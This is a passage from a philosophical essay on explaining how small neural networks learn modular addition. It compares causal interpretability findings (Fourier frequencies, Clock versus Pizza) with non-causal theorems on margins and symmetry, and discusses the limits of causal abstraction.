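*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites the case as evidence that mechanistic interpretability can also explain how networks learn. Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised for about 1,400 passes, then gradually built the angle mechanism while its loss on new pairs stayed high. Accuracy jumped only later, as training removed the memorised part. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to have driven this, because the networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives a similar account, in which the memorising and generalising parts differ in how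 efficiently they use weights.

### Why angles?

A network could also add numbers by storing a table of the answers. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training tends to produce networks that use angles instead. A network's margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, on the input where that difference is smallest. Larger weights would increase the margin, so Morwani and colleagues compared networks whose weights have the same total size.

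Their theorem is about networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) units, each of which squares its input. Any such network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- The weights of each unit follow a wave of a single frequency. This is a Fourier feature, named after the method of writing patterns as sums of waves.
- Every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2 occurs in some unit. (Higher frequencies repeat the same cosines.)

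Most of the proof is about how a unit should divide its weights among frequencies. For each frequency, a unit has one strength in its weights from *a*, one in its weights from *b*, and one in its weights to the answers. Leaving out constants, the unit's average contribution to the lead is the product of these three strengths, added up over all frequencies. The limit on weight size restricts the sum of the squares of all the strengths. Suppose that sum is 1. If the unit uses only one frequency and splits the total evenly among the three strengths, each strength is √(1/3) and their product is 0.19. If it splits the total evenly between two frequencies as well, each product is 0.07 and they add up to 0.14. So a unit that mixes frequencies gets less margin from the same weights.

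The table for *p* = 7 suggests why the network as a whole uses every frequency. The lead is 0.38 with the first frequency, 1.60 with the first two and 3.5 with all three, so the lead per frequency grows with each added frequency.

The theorem doesn't rule out adding without Fourier features. Morwani and colleagues constructed a network of the same design that gets every sum right without them, but its margin is smaller. The explanation therefore needs a reason why training produces large margins. A 2019 theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues provides part of that reason. As the penalty on weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest margin. But this result is about the best networks that exist, and training might not find them. In the experiments of Morwani and colleagues, training came close, with almost exactly one frequency in each unit. Like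 an equilibrium explanation, this explanation relies on where training ends up, not the route it takes.

### Waves from symmetry

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, derive Fourier features without mentioning training at all. In the simplest case, the input is a list of *d* numbers arranged in a circle:

1. Suppose the network's output stays the same when we shift the input one place around the circle.
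2. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. So the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones.
3. Suppose also that two sets of weights of the same size compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number of size 1. Marchetti and colleagues prove this for several kinds of model.
4. Then each shift multiplies a unit's weights by a fixed number *z*. After *d* shifts the weights are back where they started, so *z*^*d* = 1.
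5. The weights are therefore proportional to 1, *z*, *z*², and so on, which is a wave of a single frequency.

With four places, the weights might be 1, i, −1 and −i. Shifting the input multiplies the weighted sum by i or −i, which doesn't change its size. If the network's output depends only on that size, the output doesn't change either.

This argument applies to hand-built networks as much as to trained ones, so it is a clearer case of non-causal explanation than the argument from margins. However, it doesn't directly fit modular addition, because shifting *a* by one changes the sum unless we also shift *b* back by one. Marchetti and colleagues mention that others have seen Fourier features in modular arithmetic, but they don't derive those features from their theorem.

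### Where the theorems don't fit

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied doesn't meet the assumptions of either theorem.

| | Trained transformer | Margin theorem | Symmetry theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Attention, then a ReLU layer | One layer of squaring units, no attention | Open question whether it covers attention |
| Weights | Real numbers | Real numbers | Complex numbers |
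| Inputs | Learned vectors of 128 numbers | A separate input for each number | A value for each place on the circle |
| Training | 30 per cent of pairs, with ordinary weight decay | All pairs, with a vanishing penalty based on cubes of unit sizes | Not mentioned, but assumes an unchanging output |
| Frequencies used | 5 | All 56 | One per unit, and all of them under a further condition |

The transformer is wide enough for the margin theorem, which requires 448 units, because it has 512. But the theorem would lead us to expect 56 frequencies, and the network relies on five. Morwani and colleagues also trained a network with ReLU units and an ordinary penalty, and typically about 90 per cent of a unit's strength lay in one frequency. That makes it reasonable to suspect that something like the margin argument applies more widely, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

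McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, investigated the missing frequencies. Simple networks with one hidden layer used all of them, as the margin theorem implies, but adding either a second hidden layer or learned input vectors cut the number sharply. This is a causal finding, because they changed the design and observed the result. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies for *p* = 113, or 13 for a modulus of about a million, are enough for a 90 per cent probability that the right answer leads by at least a tenth of the number of frequencies. The proof explains why a few frequencies can be enough, but not why training leads to a few in one design and all of them in another.

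### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers with *p* = 59. One had ordinary attention and appeared to add angles in the way Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other gave every position the same fixed attention, and it seemed to work differently. It averaged the two numbers' positions on the circle and used the direction of the midpoint to find the answer. They call this the Pizza, and its scores follow the formula

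> |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is a weakness because some pairs with different sums have the same midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

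Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. As attention got stronger, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve instead of a circle.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract procedure. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that exactly one number will fit. On their account, each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and adding the frequencies together picks out the one candidate in all the groups.

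In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and plotted the sums entering the ReLU units, one frequency at a time. In both networks, the points fell on the same filled disc, which is what one gets by adding two positions on a circle, as a Pizza does. A Clock should put them on a circle. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also prove that if the units follow simple waves and their phases satisfy certain conditions, only a disc or the surface of a doughnut can occur. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

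This is good evidence about the values entering that layer, but the two networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network, on a scale where 1 means that the right answer's score doesn't depend on the distance between *a* and *b*. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm seems to depend on how much detail we include when we describe an algorithm.

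The dispute also affects the causal explanation, because an explanation can pass several ablation tests and still describe a step wrongly. The ablations still show that five frequencies matter. But Nanda and colleagues had fitted the ReLU units with products of waves, and McCracken and colleagues found that sums of waves fit the first layer best.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats the circle as a robust regularity across studies and notes that it contradicts a general theory of classifiers, which predicts that the representations of *p* possible answers spread out over *p* − 1 dimensions, whereas a circle needs two. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier studies had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies because they looked for the wrong waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴. To multiply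 2 by 4, we can add the exponents and get 3⁶, which is 1. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, the network's frequencies become clear and show that it is again adding on a clock.

A third paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), tracks the frequencies during training in networks with squaring units and small random starting weights. Each unit starts with a mixture of frequencies that grow at different rates. Which one comes to dominate depends on how strong each was at the start and how well its phases were aligned.

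### Which account answers which question

Once we separate the questions, most of these accounts don't get in one another's way.

| Why-question | What answers it | Kind of explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why does this transformer add correctly? | The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found and tested | Causal |
| Why is the cosine highest at the right answer? | The fact that *p* is prime and doesn't divide *k* | Non-causal |
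| Why do all largest-margin networks of one design use waves? | The theorem of Morwani and colleagues | Non-causal |
| Why must the weights be waves if shifts don't change the output? | The theorem of Marchetti and colleagues | Non-causal |
| Why can a few frequencies be enough? | The logarithmic bound of McCracken and colleagues | Non-causal |
| Why did a unit settle on one frequency rather than another? | Its starting strengths and phases | Causal |
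| Why do one network's scores look more like a Pizza's than another's? | The attention strength that Zhong and colleagues varied | Causal |
| Why did accuracy jump so late? | Weight decay and the slow removal of memorised parts | Causal |

### Do causes come first?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements. Its explanations must be about the network itself and not the software around it, they must refer to real entities, they must trace causes step by step without gaps, and they must be falsifiable. They contrast these with explanations that cite correlations, purposes or general laws. The margin theorem therefore doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability. But the definition marks the boundary of a research field, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that work outside it can be useful, so it doesn't imply that causal explanations are better.

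The requirement about real entities is also hard to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that such explanations consist of real, physical entities, yet they also call neural networks mathematical objects. They suggest that the efficiency account of grokking fails the requirement because efficiency is a hypothesised measure, but an angle inside a transformer isn't obviously more physical than efficiency. Woodward's account avoids this problem because it requires only that setting one variable would change another.

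People who give causal explanations priority often appeal to repair and control. An engineer who wants to change the transformer's behaviour can learn from Nanda and colleagues that removing frequency 42 will damage it and removing frequency 20 won't. The margin theorem doesn't describe any part of her network, but she can use it to rule out some repairs. If she wants a network of Morwani and colleagues' design that has the largest margin and no Fourier features, the theorem shows that none exists, so she can stop looking and change the penalty, the activation function or the task instead. Failed training runs could not have proved this, however many she tried. The argument from control is therefore a good reason to want causal explanations, but it doesn't show that we should want only causal ones.

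Another objection to non-causal explanations is that they are hard to test. No experiment can refute a theorem, and if a network doesn't behave as expected, a defender can always blame an unmet assumption. This is a risk when somebody uses the symmetry theorem to explain edge detectors in image networks, because edge detectors are local patterns and the theorem is about waves that run through the whole input. The margin theorem is easier to test. It implies a particular margin, one frequency per unit and the use of every frequency, and trained networks that met its assumptions could have lacked all three. The transformer used five frequencies, which showed that the result doesn't extend unchanged to other designs.

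Mechanists can also object that non-causal explanations presuppose mechanisms. The margin theorem helps explain an actual network only if training leads to large margins, which is a causal matter. This is hard to deny, but causal explanations also depend on non-causal facts. Suppose a network performed all the steps that Nanda and colleagues describe, but with modulus 12 and *k* = 2. Every cause could operate as before, yet the network would give 1 and 7 the same score, because 2 and 12 have a common factor. The causal steps produce right answers only because of a fact about numbers that no experiment on the network could change.

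Defenders of non-causal explanation also sometimes claim too much when they say that causal detail can't explain why every network converges on the same solution. Detail about one finished network can't explain this, but the study of competing frequencies covers training in general. It explains why single-frequency units are common in a whole class of networks by describing how those units grow. On the Lewis and Skow view, the theorems would also count as information about causes, so the two sides would have little left to disagree about.

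### Several circuits for one behaviour

Testing causal explanations is also a problem, because the usual experiments may not pick out a single one. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated this with networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

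The first of these can happen in the incubator alarm. Suppose its third unit, which always equals the second, now feeds the score with the same weight as the second. At −3, 0 and 3 degrees, the first and second units together give the right responses, and so do the first and third. A researcher looking for the smallest working circuit could report either pair.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has one underlying explanation. They require a faithful explanation to match the network's internal values at each layer as well as its outputs, which rules out some rivals. The requirement doesn't favour either pair of units, but perhaps it shouldn't, because the correct causal claim is that either the second or the third unit is enough. Finding two circuits doesn't show that there is no fact about how the alarm works. This argument is harder to make when one circuit has two incompatible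 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to support prediction and control, and that anyone who wants a unique explanation may need stricter criteria.

### When any algorithm fits

Many researchers make the idea of finding an algorithm in a network precise through causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network, intervene on both, and check whether the results agree. Suppose we have two candidate algorithms for the working incubator alarm:

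- **Distance:** work out how far the temperature is from the target, and sound the alarm if the distance is more than 2.
- **Two checks:** work out whether the incubator is more than 2 degrees too hot and whether it is more than 2 degrees too cold, and sound the alarm if either is true.

The two algorithms agree at every temperature, but an intervention can distinguish them. We match the hot check with h₁ and the cold check with h₂, then copy h₁ from a run at *x* = 2 into a run at *x* = −1. Neither check was true in either run, so under the second algorithm the alarm should stay silent. But h₁ is now 2 and h₂ is 1, so the score is 1 and the alarm sounds. If we instead match the distance with h₁ + h₂, which is now 3, the first algorithm gives the right result. Causal abstraction can therefore distinguish algorithms whose outputs are always the same.

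In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that this power depends on restricting how we match variables with parts. Suppose we use a translation table to determine what to write, instead of copying h₁ directly. If both checks should be false, the table writes zero into both units. If a check should be true, it writes 3 into the matching unit. The alarm now passes every test for the two-checks algorithm, but it passes because of the table, and a similar table would succeed with any network that has some internal state for each output.

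Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. They also obtained perfect scores on a test of causal abstraction with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

The usual reply is to allow only simple translations, normally linear ones. This blocks the trick but assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction gives no reason to believe that. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued the same year that we should approach these questions through generalisation and prediction. Prediction helps against a translation fitted to a limited set of examples, but not against the table for the alarm, which works at every temperature. A control experiment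 on a random network would catch both. If a matching method fits an algorithm to the random network as well as to the trained one, its success with the trained network is no evidence that training produced that algorithm.

Modular multiplication suggests another safeguard, preferring rearrangements that a researcher could have written down before looking at any weights. Researchers could not see the algorithm until they ordered the numbers by their exponents, which is a nonlinear rearrangement. But that ordering comes from the arithmetic of the task, so it is much less suspicious than a table adjusted until the test succeeds.

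### Complements that could compete

Räz's pluralism fits the modular addition studies well. Under his classification, an account of how trained weights produce answers is compatible with an account of how training produced the weights, and with a theorem about a whole class of networks. But pluralism doesn't make every proposed explanation succeed. The symmetry theorem still doesn't explain the transformer, because nobody has shown that the transformer meets the theorem's assumptions.

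Holly Andersen's view that causal and mathematical explanations complement each other also fits most of the questions in the table above. But two of the accounts can be used to explain the same fact, that each unit in a trained network of squaring units uses a single frequency. The margin theorem suggests that mixing frequencies would waste weight. The study of training suggests that one frequency outgrew the others early on. Both explanations could be right, if this early growth is how training reaches a large margin.

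Evidence could also favour the causal explanation of why each unit uses a single frequency. Suppose researchers recorded the margin and the mixture of frequencies throughout training, and found that units settled on one frequency while the margin was still far below its maximum. Suppose units still used single frequencies when researchers stopped training at that point or changed the penalty so that mixed frequencies gave the largest margin. The single frequencies would then not depend on margin maximisation, even though the theorem correctly describes the networks with the largest margin.
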